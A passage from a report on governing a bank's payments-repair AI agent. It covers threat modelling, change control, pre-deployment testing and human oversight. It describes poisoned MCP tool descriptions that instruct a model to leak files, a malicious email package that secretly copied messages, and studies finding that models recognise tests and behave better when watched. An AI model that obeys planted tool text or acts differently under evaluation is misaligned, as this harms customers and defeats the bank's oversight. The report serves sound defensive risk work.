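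| The controller gives it when it should not | The agent releases a payment to an account number it has guessed |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent releases a payment before the customer answers a question about the account |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The agent goes on releasing payments after the manager has suspended repairs |

The team needs to list late payment as a separate hazard in the first step, because the hazard about unconfirmed accounts does not cover it. Otherwise, the team could solve every problem by blocking more payments.

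The guessed account number could have several causes. The clerk's instruction may have made an empty queue look like the only acceptable result. The customer-record tool may have returned its closest match without saying that there were two. The agent may have made the same guess before and received only the message that the payment went through, because the complaint reached a clerk instead. Each scenario leads to a requirement:

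- The queue report counts a case sent to a clerk as cleared, and doubtful payments may miss the cut-off.
- The customer-record tool returns every possible match, along with the number of matches.
- The release tool rejects any account that a separate program or a clerk has not confirmed.
- The payments manager receives complaints about the agent's releases and can suspend its right to make them.

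A developer can build and a tester can check all four requirements. The requirement on the release tool is the most important because it works even if the team has misunderstood why the agent guessed. It would also stop a guess that came from a goal the bank never set.

Each of the agent's four possible effects, such as releasing a payment or saving a note, can be unsafe in four ways. The team therefore has 16 questions to answer, which seems manageable alongside the 28 influences it examined with STRIDE. STPA would be much harder to apply to an agent with a command line, because the team could not list every command the agent might run.

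STPA helps the team find less obvious unsafe scenarios by having it ask about every command, rather than only releases. For instance, sending a case to a clerk is unsafe if the agent's note leaves out a customer's complaint. The team could prevent this by having the tool that sends the case attach all complaints automatically. STPA does not estimate how often an unsafe action will occur, and the team still has to think of the scenarios.

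## What counts as a change, and who supplies the parts

A threat model describes the payments-repair agent as it is when the team finishes its work. The bank approves the agent based on that description, so the approval means little if the agent behaves differently a month later.

Change control, the process meant to prevent this, relies on three terms. A configuration is the set of parts and settings that make up a running system, such as its program version and payment limit. A change adds, alters or removes a part or setting. ITIL, a widely used guide to managing IT services, defines a change more broadly, as adding, modifying or removing anything that could directly or indirectly affect a service. A release is a group of approved changes that the bank puts into production together.

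Under ITIL's definition, the agent changes whenever it saves a note in its memory, but in practice change control handles only the changes that someone requests. The bank can detect other changes to a conventional program by comparing the fingerprints of the approved program and the one on the server. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's exact contents. If the two match, the server is running the approved code. This check works equally well for the agent's tools and the program that runs its loop, but a match does not show that the agent still chooses payees as it did in its tests.

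### Changes without a code release

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists model updates, prompts and third-party modifications as things that can change an AI system's behaviour after validation. The payments-repair agent's behaviour can also change when its documents, memory or permissions change.

| What changes | Who changes it | Does the agent's owner hear of it? | Does ordinary change control see it? |
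|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier, or the bank's developers if they choose the version | Depends on the contract | Only if the bank chooses the version |
| System prompt | Developers or payments staff | Usually | Only if the bank stores the prompt with reviewed code |
| Tool or connector | Developers, or a company that runs a tool server | Not always | Yes if the bank adds it; no if it appears on a supplier's server |
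| Retrieved documents | Staff who edit the payments manual | Rarely | No |
| Memory | The agent itself | No | No |
| Permissions | Access administrators | Not always | Often only as an access request |

Permission changes are easy to leave out of the threat model because they already have their own approval step. Suppose an administrator raises the agent's release limit from $10,000 to $25,000 at the request of the payments department. The access team confirms that the requester is allowed to ask for this and closes the ticket, but the threat model still lists the old limit. Steptoe points out that a change in an agent's authority can alter its risk even if the AI model stays the same. Mayer Brown advises banks to put any expansion of an agent's access, integrations or autonomy through change control.

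### Which changes should reopen the threat model

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that a bank may reassess an AI system after a "material change", and may revisit privacy when the model, provider, data or purpose changes. The bank still needs a test that developers can use to decide whether a particular change is material.

Suppose the payments-repair agent saves a note after one repair in ten, and each note counts as a change. That makes 200 changes a day, or 4,000 in a month of 20 working days.

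| Change | Number in the month |
|---|---|
| Notes saved in memory | 4,000 |
| Edits to the payments manual | 12 |
| Edits to the system prompt | 6 |
| Code releases for the tools | 4 |
| New model version | 1 |
| New connector, which reads suppliers' emails | 1 |
| Higher release limit | 1 |

If every change reopened the threat model, the agent would spend most of its time waiting for reviews. It repairs 200 payments an hour and would save a note, which would count as a change, after about three minutes. If each review took an hour, the agent would repair fewer than 100 payments in a ten-hour day instead of 2,000.

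If the team reopened the threat model only for code releases, it would look at 4 of the 25 changes other than notes. It could miss the higher limit and the email connector, which lets any outsider who can email the bank put text into the model's input.

A better rule uses the threat model's own contents. The team has already examined which sources of text could cause which effects, and which checks in code stand between them. It should therefore reopen the threat model when a change does any of the following:

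- gives the model a new source of text, or lets new people write to an existing source
- gives the agent a new effect, or widens an existing one
- removes or weakens a check that the threat model relies on

A new model version or an edited prompt does none of these, but it can make the agent worse at its job. After either change, the bank reruns its acceptance tests and reopens the threat model only if the results fall outside the range it approved. It logs all other changes.

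In the example month, the team reopens the threat model for the email connector and again for the higher limit. Suppose it does so a third time because one of the four code releases removes the check on payees' names. The new model version and the six prompt edits lead to seven test runs. If each reopening takes a day, the rule adds three days of work for the team and some computing time.

The twelve edits to the manual show a weakness in the rule. Suppose one of them tells staff to ignore endings such as "Ltd" and "Services" when they compare company names. The rule only requires the bank to log this edit, because the same people can write to the manual as before. The edit does little harm if the release tool compares full names. Without that check, the agent would make the Norfield error routinely instead of occasionally. The bank should therefore treat an edit to any page the agent can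 retrieve like a prompt edit. This would add 12 test runs.

Memory needs a different trigger for testing, because no single note justifies a test but several thousand may matter together. The bank could run the tests monthly on a copy of the agent with its current memory, even if nobody has reported a change. These tests might also reveal a change that a supplier did not announce, though perhaps weeks late.

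These additions bring the month's total to three reopenings and 20 test runs. The numbers are invented. A team that edits its prompt every day would want a shorter set of tests for small edits. The rule also depends on an up-to-date threat model, because the team needs a list of existing text sources to tell whether one is new.

### What a bill of materials can name

To apply the rule, the bank has to know the agent's components. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The US government's minimum elements for an SBOM, published in 2021, include each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for AI models and datasets in 2023 and 2024, and people often call a list that uses these fields an AI bill of materials.

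For the payments-repair agent, such a list could name the language model with its supplier and exact version, the six tools, any outside connectors, and the 5,000 old payments that the validators used. The bank could add fingerprints of the system prompt and the manual. The entry for the model's training data would probably be almost empty, because suppliers of commercial models disclose little about it.

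The list is most useful when somebody finds a flaw in a component. If a connector turns out to contain malicious code, a bank with 300 agents can search their lists and find the affected ones in minutes instead of asking 300 owners.

But nobody can predict the agent's behaviour from a list of its parts. Two copies of the agent could have identical lists, and one could still pay Norfield Services because of a misleading note in its memory that the other lacks. Even if the list included every note, a reviewer could not tell from it how often the model confuses two similar names.

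The bank can partly make up for this by attaching test results to the list. If the record shows that a particular combination of model, prompt, manual and tools repaired 99% of the old payments correctly, that is meaningful evidence. When any entry changes, the record still shows which configuration achieved the 99%, so nobody can reuse the figure for the new one without anyone noticing.

### Tool servers and poisoned descriptions

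Other companies may write or run the Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers from which an agent gets tools. The agent's program requests a list of tools from each server, which returns their names, descriptions and arguments. The program then adds this information to the model's input.

Whoever controls the server therefore writes text that the model reads, even if the model never calls that server's tools. A poisoned tool description contains instructions to the model. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a tool that added two numbers. Its description contained instructions to read the user's private files and pass their contents in an extra argument, while the user saw what looked like ordinary addition. The company also warned that a server could replace a harmless description with a poisoned one after the user had approved the tool.

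Suppose the bank connects the payments-repair agent to a supplier's server that checks the format of foreign account numbers. The server's tool descriptions become an eighth source of text, which raises the number of influences the team has to examine from 28 to 32 (8 × 4). One of the four new influences is "a supplier's tool description causes a release". Because of these additions, connecting the server should reopen the threat model, and under the rule above it does.

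An attacker can also change the server's code. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email, was secretly copying messages to an outside address. Fifteen versions had worked normally before version 1.0.16 added a line of code that blind-copied every email to that address. Postmark, the email service whose name the package used, said it had no connection to the package.

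A security review of any earlier version would have found nothing wrong with the package's behaviour. A bank that updated its packages automatically would have received the malicious version, while a bank that stayed on an approved version until somebody reviewed the next one would have avoided it. Once the report came out, an SBOM would have shown which agents were using version 1.0.16, though it would not have prevented the theft.

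FINOS's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), lists compromised MCP servers among the distinct risks of agents. It recommends tool allowlisting, which limits an agent to approved tools, as a baseline control. A list that records only names would have let the malicious version through, because the package's name had not changed. The bank's list should also record the approved version, along with fingerprints of the code and the tool descriptions, and the agent's program should refuse anything that differs.

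This works best if the bank runs its own copy of the server. If a supplier runs it, the bank can still fingerprint the descriptions it receives but cannot see the code, so it should assume that the supplier can read and alter everything that passes through the server. It may then be acceptable to send an account number for a format check, but not the whole payment record.

### What model suppliers promise

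The language model is the part the bank can inspect least. A supplier may let customers "pin" a model, which means requesting an exact dated version instead of a general name that always leads to the newest one. Pinning prevents a new version from suddenly replacing the approved one, but only until the supplier retires the approved version. In 2025 OpenAI offered dated versions of its models and published shutdown dates for those it was withdrawing. Anthropic's policy that year was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Such policies can change, and cloud platforms that resell the models set their own terms, so a bank needs the notice period in its contract.

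Sixty days is not long for a bank to replace a model. If testing the replacement takes two weeks, running it alongside the old model takes four and getting approval takes two, the process takes 56 days and leaves four to fix any problems the bank finds.

Pinning also does not prevent changes to the supplier's surrounding systems. Anthropic reported that three faults in its infrastructure made some of Claude's responses worse in August and September 2025, although the models themselves had not changed. A bill of materials would therefore not have shown any change.

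### Who should have to tell the bank

JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the FSB in July, counts model providers, tool servers, connectors and data sources among an agent's material dependencies. JPMorganChase wants firms to consider how an agent would respond if one of these became unavailable or behaved differently after an update. A bank may need information from its suppliers to do this, so the company asks for policy expectations that third parties maintain baseline controls and are adequately transparent with their customers.

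JPMorganChase has an interest in such duties because they would move some of the cost of oversight to its suppliers. But the present arrangement leaves the bank responsible for parts it cannot see. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) states that using third parties does not diminish a bank's responsibility to operate safely and lawfully. In September 2026 four US agencies proposed a replacement that would still leave banks liable for what their providers do in regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal is not final, and Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December.

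Baseline duties would probably help small banks most. JPMorganChase can negotiate with a model supplier, while a community bank may have to accept standard terms. A free package such as postmark-mcp may come with no negotiable contract. Under the 2023 guidance, a third-party relationship may exist without a contract or payment, so a bank could be responsible for managing the risk of a tool even if the tool's author has no obligations to the bank.

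For now, the bank has to get these promises by contract, because the OCC's framework puts no duty on suppliers. The framework encourages banks to consider whether suppliers must give advance notice of material changes to models or AI functions, according to National Law Review.

The usefulness of a notice clause depends on how it defines "material". Suppose an update leaves a model's average scores unchanged but makes it slightly worse at telling similar names apart, and the agent's error rate rises from 1% to 2%. The supplier might honestly consider the update minor, even though the bank's wrong releases rise from 15 a day to 30. The bank would do better to ask for notice of every change to the model it calls and judge for itself which changes matter. A supplier with thousands of customers may refuse, in which case the bank needs the monthly tests even more.

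Suppliers can also add AI to a product the bank already uses. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* warns that they may do this without any corresponding change to the bank's contractual protections. Suppose the supplier of the bank's customer-record software adds automatic summaries, and the payments-repair agent's lookup tool starts returning a summary instead of the original fields. If the summary gives an out-of-date account number, the agent may use it. Nobody has changed the agent, and the people who accepted the software update may not know that an agent reads those records.

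The summaries may come from yet another company's model. Greenberg Traurig calls these "nested" or fourth-party arrangements, in which the bank may have no contract with the AI provider and may not know that it depends on one. The bank is still accountable. It can reduce the problem by requiring each supplier to name the AI providers behind its product, and by having the lookup tool reject any field not in the approved format.

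### Comparing the approved system with the deployed one

Some of these changes alter the system's structure, and software can check the structure for them. The Common Architecture Language Model (CALM) is an open-source specification from FINOS for describing a software architecture as text that people and programs can read. In FINOS's example, a trading screen and an orders service are "nodes", and a "relationship" connects them. A CALM description of the payments-repair agent would have a node for each of the 18 elements in its data-flow diagram and a relationship for each permitted flow. The team could attach controls, such as the limit on the release tool, to individual nodes.

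A bank would use CALM roughly as follows:

1. Architects write a pattern, which is a reusable, pre-approved architecture. One for payment agents might require every release tool to connect to a policy service.
2. A team describes its own system in CALM.
3. A command checks the description against the pattern and reports errors and warnings, as Tessl's *Validate Command* explains.
4. The team adds this check to the automated steps that run on every proposed code change. Departures from the design then show up while developers are reviewing the change, according to FINOS's *CALM for engineering leaders*.

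Patterns can also speed up approval. In *Morgan Stanley Open Sources CALM*, Jim Gough, an engineer at the bank, says that a team that departs from the standard patterns is "going to have to involve all the risk people". This is a sensible use of reviewers' time for conventional software, but it carries a risk for agents, because two agents can fit the same pattern and have very different prompts, models and error rates. A bank could let the pattern shorten the review of an agent's structure but should still require separate test results for each agent.

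FINOS told the FSB that describing architecture this way lets firms ensure that the deployed architecture matches the approved one. But the check in step 3 compares two texts, so it is informative about the running system only if the description is accurate, for example because a program generates it from the servers' actual connections. If developers write the description by hand and forget the email connector, the check will still pass.

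With an accurate description, CALM could detect many of the changes that reopen the threat model under the rule above, including a seventh tool, a new data store, or a release tool that no longer connects to the policy service. It could also detect a change of model if the description records the version. The bank could store fingerprints of the prompt and the tool descriptions with the CALM description and have another program compare them. This would show that the text had changed, but not whether the new wording makes the agent pay the wrong people.

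CALM would not detect a new note in memory, a supplier's fault that leaves the version number unchanged, or the Norfield error.

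## What testing before deployment can show

The bank has to run the payments-repair agent on test cases to find out whether a new prompt makes it pay the wrong people. Testers can try only a tiny share of the messages the agent might receive, so the deployment reviewers need to know how much a good result rules out.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to cause harm, such as a release tool that accepts requests from any program on the network. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

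Developers usually measure test coverage, the share of a system that tests exercise, in lines of code. This is a poor measure for an agent because every repair runs the same loop. Ten test cases might run nearly every line of the program but show only ten of the model's choices of payee. A better measure is the share of the threat model's 28 possible influences that testers have tried to exploit. If they have attacked through other banks' messages but never through the payments manual, the test report should list the manual as untested.

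### What each kind of test finds

Code scanners search source code for known error patterns without running it. In the payments-repair agent, a scanner might find a password left in the code or a database command built from unchecked text, but it cannot examine how the model chooses a payee.

Penetration testers attack the running system through its connections and permissions. If the release tool compares each amount with 10,000 but ignores the currency, a tester could release £9,500, which is worth more than $10,000. A tester might also send two $4,000 releases at the same moment when the agent has already released $1,995,000 that day. Either release alone would keep the total below the $2 million daily limit, so the policy service may approve both and let the total exceed it. A scanner would probably miss these flaws because neither matches a standard pattern of bad code.

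Red teamers imitate an attacker with a goal, such as moving $9,000 to an account the attacker controls, and may combine several methods of attack. They spend much of their time on wording when the target is an agent. They might write a message that makes the model choose the wrong reason code, or edit a page of the manual and wait for the agent to retrieve it.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful exercise shows only that these testers did not find a way in during the time they had. The test report should therefore record their effort and what they knew. Approvers learn much more from "Two testers who had read the system prompt tried 400 messages over ten days" than from "no findings".

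### Flaws without a line of code

Security teams usually handle vulnerabilities in a cycle. Someone finds a flaw, the team scores its severity, a developer patches it, and a tester confirms the patch. The currency flaw fits this cycle well because once the developer adds a conversion to dollars, the tester's 9,500-pound payment fails every time.

Suppose a red teamer finds a sentence that makes the model report an invalid account number when the account has actually been closed. The model can answer the same input differently each time, and the sentence works in 3 runs out of 100. The developer has no faulty line of code to correct. The severity is also hard to score, because the risk depends on how many times an attacker tries. At a 3% success rate, a fraudster who sends the sentence in 100 messages has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

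Confirming a fix takes more work too. If the developers reword the prompt and the sentence fails on the next run, they have learned almost nothing, because it already failed 97% of the time. They would need 99 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate had fallen below 3%. Even then, a paraphrase of the sentence might still work, and the original might work again after the supplier updates the model.

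The bank should therefore keep every successful attack and repeat it at each retest. It should also leave the finding open, with a measured success rate, a date for the next measurement and a control in code that limits the damage. Here, the control is the program that searches the customer's past payments, which works because the attacker's sentence cannot add an account to that history.

### What 300 clean test cases show

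Statistics can show more about ordinary mistakes. Suppose the bank runs the agent on 300 old failed payments and finds no wrongful release, meaning a payment to an account that does not belong to the intended payee. The true rate of wrongful releases could still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

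(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/300 = 1%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The shortcut, 3 divided by the number of clean cases, works for any large test. At 2,000 cases a day, a 1% rate means 20 wrongful releases a day.

| Test cases with no wrongful release | 95% upper bound on the rate | Wrongful releases a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
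| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.1 |

Twenty wrongful releases a day is an upper bound, and an agent that passes 300 cases may well make far fewer. But to rule out more than one a day, a bank needs the agent to pass about 6,000 cases without an error.

One wrongful release in 6,000 cases raises the bound to about 4.7/6,000, or 1.6 a day. If the developers fix that error, they need to test the agent on new cases. A clean result on the same 6,000 would be weaker evidence than it looks, because they have adjusted the agent to those cases.

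Repeating cases does not help much either. If the 6,000 results come from 200 payments that the agent repaired 30 times each, they show how consistently it handles those 200 payments. For payments in general, the bank should count them as 200 cases, which gives an upper bound of 1.5%, or 30 wrongful releases a day.

A shadow run would supply 6,000 different cases in three days. The agent works through the live queue while clerks make the real repairs, and a substitute release tool records the agent's requests without sending any money. The clerks' answers provide a comparison, but clerks also make mistakes, so someone has to investigate each disagreement. Spreading the cases over several months would be better, because three ordinary days might not include a month-end rush or public holiday.

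### When an attacker chooses the cases

Like the validators' estimate from 5,000 old payments, all these figures assume that the test cases resemble live ones. The test estimates an average. Each possible case *x* has its own probability *f*(*x*) of causing a wrongful release, and the average weights each probability by how often that case occurs:

average rate = sum over all cases of (share of cases that are *x*) × *f*(*x*)

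A fraudster can look for the message with the highest *f*(*x*) and send only that one. Suppose one message in ten million has wording that misleads the agent 90% of the time. Such messages add less than one in ten million to the average rate, and a random sample of 6,000 messages would almost certainly not include one, but a fraudster who finds the wording would succeed 90% of the time.

Testing more random cases would make the estimated rate of honest mistakes more precise but would barely help against a fraudster, who searches for the messages the agent handles worst. Attack tests help more because the testers search for those messages too. Their success rate still depends on their skill, time and knowledge, as the adaptive attacks on published injection defences showed. The bank should therefore report the attack success rate separately from the error rate on ordinary payments, because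 an average of the two would measure neither.

### Benchmarks of financial agents

Several 2026 benchmarks test language models or agents on financial tasks. *FinVault* (2026) covers six areas, including payment and settlement, and tests ten models against eight attack techniques. It measures the attack success rate and a "vulnerability rate", the share of vulnerabilities that at least one technique can exploit.

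The average attack success rate can differ widely from the vulnerability rate, which is the share of vulnerabilities that at least one technique exploits. If each of the eight techniques works on 10% of the vulnerabilities, the average attack success rate is 10%. The vulnerability rate is also 10% if all eight exploit the same vulnerabilities, but it is 80% if no two exploit the same one. A fraudster can try all eight, so a deployment review should give more weight to the vulnerability rate.

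*FinVault* also measures how often a defence raises a false alarm. This matters because a detector could stop every attack by blocking everything, including legitimate cases. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of the payments-repair agent's 2,000 daily cases, it would send 100 legitimate cases to clerks, enough work for two people.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tests nine model configurations across four agent frameworks (the software that runs an agent's loop). In its finance tests, malicious requests from users fall into 20 risk categories. The researchers first give the agents each harmful goal openly, then disguise it with red-teaming techniques. The difference between the two results shows how much an agent's safety depends on the harmful goal being stated openly.

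In another 13 categories, the user is honest and the attacker can only plant text in the agent's surroundings, which is closer to the $9,000 fraud. The platform also measures how many legitimate tasks each agent completes, so an agent cannot look safe just by failing at everything. But one of the four kinds of attack in these 13 categories is trade manipulation, and the policies they cite include US securities rules, so a good score would be weak evidence about a payments agent.

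A success rate also gives every successful attack the same weight, whether the attack makes the payments-repair agent send one unnecessary case to a clerk or send $9,000 to a fraudster. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) studies automated red teaming, in which software carries out the attacks, and adjusts its scoring for risk. Its benchmark consists of prompts that describe financial misconduct, so it is more useful for testing what a dishonest clerk could get a model to do than for testing what a hostile message could get an honest clerk's agent to do.

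A bank can use these benchmarks to choose models and borrow attack techniques, but they do not give the error rate of its own agent, which has a different prompt, tools and release checks. The tested models also become outdated quickly. Those in *FinVault* include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, which newer models have surpassed.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that they had trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Covert actions became much rarer in tests but did not disappear. The models' written reasoning showed that they often recognised they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this made them behave better. Part of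 the improvement might therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

Later that month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also recognise tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals that it was being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more often. These findings concern older models, but newer, more capable ones are probably at least as good at recognising tests.

The payments-repair agent could easily recognise a test if the supplier were called "Test Vendor 1" and every amount were a round number. This may not matter much for the Norfield error, because behaving well in a test does not help a model tell two similar names apart. It matters more when testing whether the agent would use a supervisor's override code, because a clean result might mean that the agent stays within its limits, or only that it does so when a test is obvious.

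A shadow run reduces this problem because it uses real cases, as long as the substitute release tool gives the same replies as the genuine one. But it probably contains few attacks on the agent, because fraudsters have little reason to target one that cannot yet release money. The bank has to add those attacks itself and make them look like ordinary correspondence.

### Testing the whole workflow

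The OCC also recognises in its examiner framework that conventional validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary. According to National Law Review, the framework encourages testing for hostile inputs, false statements presented as fact, and different behaviour when prompts are similar. Steptoe describes this as a weakness of "point-in-time" validation, which the bank carries out once and then relies on.

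The OCC does not reject validation or prescribe a replacement. Morrison Foerster explain that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of model risk activities to how much a system's outputs vary and how quickly it changes. The OCC (2026) itself suggests that uses with more serious consequences may need "more independent validation". For the payments-repair agent, that could mean using testers who do not report to the payments manager, who benefits if the agent goes live on time.

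According to Greenberg Traurig, the framework mentions adversarial, subjective, red-team and "LLM-as-a-judge" testing. In LLM-as-a-judge testing, a language model grades another system's outputs. The bank does not need this method to check account numbers, because it knows the correct ones for past payments. The method could help with grading the agent's notes to clerks, which have no single correct wording.

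But the judge can wrongly flag more good notes than there are bad ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 notes omit an important complaint. A judge that catches 95% of bad notes and wrongly flags 5% of good ones would flag 9 or 10 bad notes and about 50 good ones. The bank would measure an error rate of about 6% when the true rate is 1%. A person should therefore read the roughly 60 flagged notes, which is much less work than reading all 1,000.

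JPMorganChase argues that testing should generally go beyond the model to the whole workflow, including tool calls, retrieval, memory and the program that coordinates them. For higher-risk agents, it wants firms to consider additional tests of whether someone can get the agent to act outside its purpose or authority.

Testing the model alone would miss many failures. Suppose the payment system takes 40 seconds to confirm that it has released a payment, but the agent's program waits only 30. The program reports a failure, and the agent sends the request again. The model's response to the reported failure is sensible, but the supplier may receive two payments. To find this problem, testers have to delay the payment system's reply and check that the release tool rejects the second request.

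JPMorganChase also recommends that, for some uses, tests check important intermediate steps as well as the final outcome. For example, an agent making a payment might read 40 unrelated customers' records before finding the right account number. A test that checked only the payment would pass it. The bank adds that testing before deployment may not be enough, particularly for more capable or higher-risk agents.

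### What a deployment review can sign

The evidence supports a claim about the worst outcome that the payments-repair agent's permissions allow. The approvers can have confidence in that claim because ordinary code enforces the limits. The evidence also supports an error rate measured on stated cases, but it does not support a claim that nobody can misuse the agent.

The approved actions also need to be clear. Mayer Brown report that, according to the OCC, a purpose statement may separate what a system can do autonomously from what requires "review, approval, abstention, or escalation". A statement for the payments-repair agent could read as follows, with invented test results:

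> This approval covers the payments-repair agent with the model, prompt, manual, memory and tools in the attached list of components. The agent may release a failed payment below $10,000 if nobody has released it since, the amount matches the original instruction, and the customer has paid the same account before under exactly the same payee name. It sends all other cases to a clerk, and it may read only the records of the customer whose payment it is repairing. Its releases cannot exceed $2 million a day, so up to $10 million could go to the wrong recipients if every release were wrong and nobody noticed for five working days. Code outside the model enforces the limits, and independent testers found no way around them. The testers also chose 6,000 different failed payments at random from the past six months, and the agent made two wrongful releases. If live payments resemble these, the 95%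 upper bound is about two wrongful releases a day. Two testers who knew the design spent ten days trying to redirect payments, and succeeded only when the customer had already paid the account they controlled under the same name. This result does not predict how often a real attacker would succeed. The bank does not claim that the agent will always follow its instructions or that nobody can mislead it. The payments manager accepts the remaining risk for six months, or until a change requires a new review.

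The $10 million figure is the most important number for the payments manager because it does not depend on how the model behaves or how clever an attacker is. If the bank cannot accept that figure, it can lower the daily limit or find wrong payments sooner, but further tests of the model would not change it. The figure covers only money that the agent releases, so the approvers still have to consider late payments and leaks of customer data separately.

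The wrongful-release rate does not need to be zero. If the average wrongful release costs the bank $500 after recoveries, two a day would cost about $250,000 over a year of 250 working days. The manager can compare this with what the agent saves and with the cost of clerks' mistakes.

### People are approved on imperfect evidence too

A payments manager might object that clerks don't have to complete 6,000 cases without an error. The bank hires a clerk after an interview and references, and perhaps supervises the first month. At 50 repairs a day, the clerk completes 1,000 cases in that month. If all are correct, the upper bound on the clerk's error rate is 0.3%, and nobody can prove that the clerk will never steal or be deceived.

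This is a good argument against demanding proof that an agent is safe. It also shows that a bank may have more direct evidence about an agent's repairs than about a new clerk's. But at the same 0.3% error rate, a clerk who handles 50 cases a day makes about one mistake every seven working days, while the agent makes six a day because it handles far more cases. Fraud widens the gap, because a message that misleads the agent could work again across its whole queue.

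The bank should therefore start the agent with less authority than it may eventually have, as it would a new clerk. For example, it could set the daily limit at $200,000 for the first 60 working days. If a supervisor checked 50 randomly chosen releases each day during that period, the next review would have 3,000 more cases, all from live work.

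## Approval, monitoring and shutdown in operation

After the bank has approved the payments-repair agent, the supervisor continues to test it by checking 50 live releases a day. The agent decides which account to pay only when it reads the case, and every day it receives messages that nobody has tested it on. JPMorganChase writes that agent behaviour "may materialize at execution time". Some of the assurance therefore has to come from human oversight and from run-time controls, which are checks that act while the agent works.

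### Before, during or after the action

A person can review and approve an agent's output or action before it takes effect, which the OCC's framework calls a "human in the loop", according to National Law Review. A person can also actively monitor the agent while it operates independently, with the practical ability to step in, which the framework calls a "human on the loop". A third option is to review the agent's actions afterwards.

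In the example, a clerk who approves an $18,000 repair is in the loop. A supervisor who watches the smaller releases is meant to be on the loop, but the agent makes 1,500 of them in a ten-hour day, or one every 24 seconds. Nobody can examine a payment in that time, and Greenberg Traurig note that monitoring may be ineffective if it leaves too little time to intervene. The supervisor can stop the flow of payments but not a particular payment. The bank could fix this by holding each release for 15 minutes, so that about 38 payments would be waiting at any moment and the supervisor could pull out a doubtful one.

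According to National Law Review, the OCC also warns that clicking a button will not necessarily count as meaningful oversight, and that a reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or halt an action. A clerk who sees only "Norfield, $4,200, approve?" does not have enough information to do this. The screen should show the payee's full name from the original instruction beside the account holder's name.

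The Financial Stability Board's final guidance tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, CNA reports. It considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. JPMorganChase would base such boundaries on an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and external impact, and would have some actions need approval from two people and prohibit others outright. Triggers for the payments-repair agent might include:

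- an amount of $10,000 or more
- more than one past payee with a similar name
- an account that the customer first paid in the last 30 days
- an open complaint about an earlier payment to the same supplier

The second trigger would catch the Norfield error. The third would catch a fraudster who sells the customer something cheap to get an account into the payment history, unless the fraudster waits a month. The release tool, not the agent, should apply all four triggers, because an agent that misjudges a case may also misjudge whether to ask about it.

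### The cost of approval

If a clerk takes three minutes to check a proposed repair, approving all 2,000 cases takes 100 hours of staff time a day. Approving only 400 takes 20 hours. In the example, the agent releases another 1,500 cases itself, and clerks handle the 100 it cannot repair from scratch.

Nominal approval takes much less time. HackerNoon's *The Oversight Fatigue Problem* illustrates this with a worker who has approved 94 decisions by 11 a.m., at an average of eleven seconds each. At that pace, one person could approve all 2,000 repairs in about six hours, and the bank would have a record of human approval for every payment.

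Financial firms have told the Bank of England that agents challenge the human-in-the-loop concept, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). At roundtables that the Bank reported on in February, they urged a shift towards testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. The firms have an interest in this position because they would pay for the approvals, but the arithmetic supports it for an agent with the payments-repair agent's volume.

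### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. According to HackerNoon, the most consistent finding in a 2025 review of 35 studies, in fields including healthcare and finance, was that people agreed with incorrect AI recommendations.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study from November. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked.

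The physicians rejected some of the AI's answers. The AI was always wrong in the final stage, so someone who agreed with it every time would have scored zero. More worrying for a bank, the popular remedy of making people form their own view before they see the AI's answer failed. In the final stage, the group that had to do this scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the answer first. The task was a laboratory exercise, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly. The study varied the AI's reliability and not the number of cases, so it does not measure fatigue.

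Approvers of a good agent have a different difficulty because mistakes are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched images for tools, in a task similar to baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A clerk who has just approved 99 correct payment repairs is in a similar position, although checking a payment is not a visual search.

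The best evidence on agents comes from software development. In February 2026 Anthropic published data on how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so many were still overseeing the agent, but by supervising its work instead of approving each step. Supervision may be sensible for code, which a developer can usually restore, but less so for payments.

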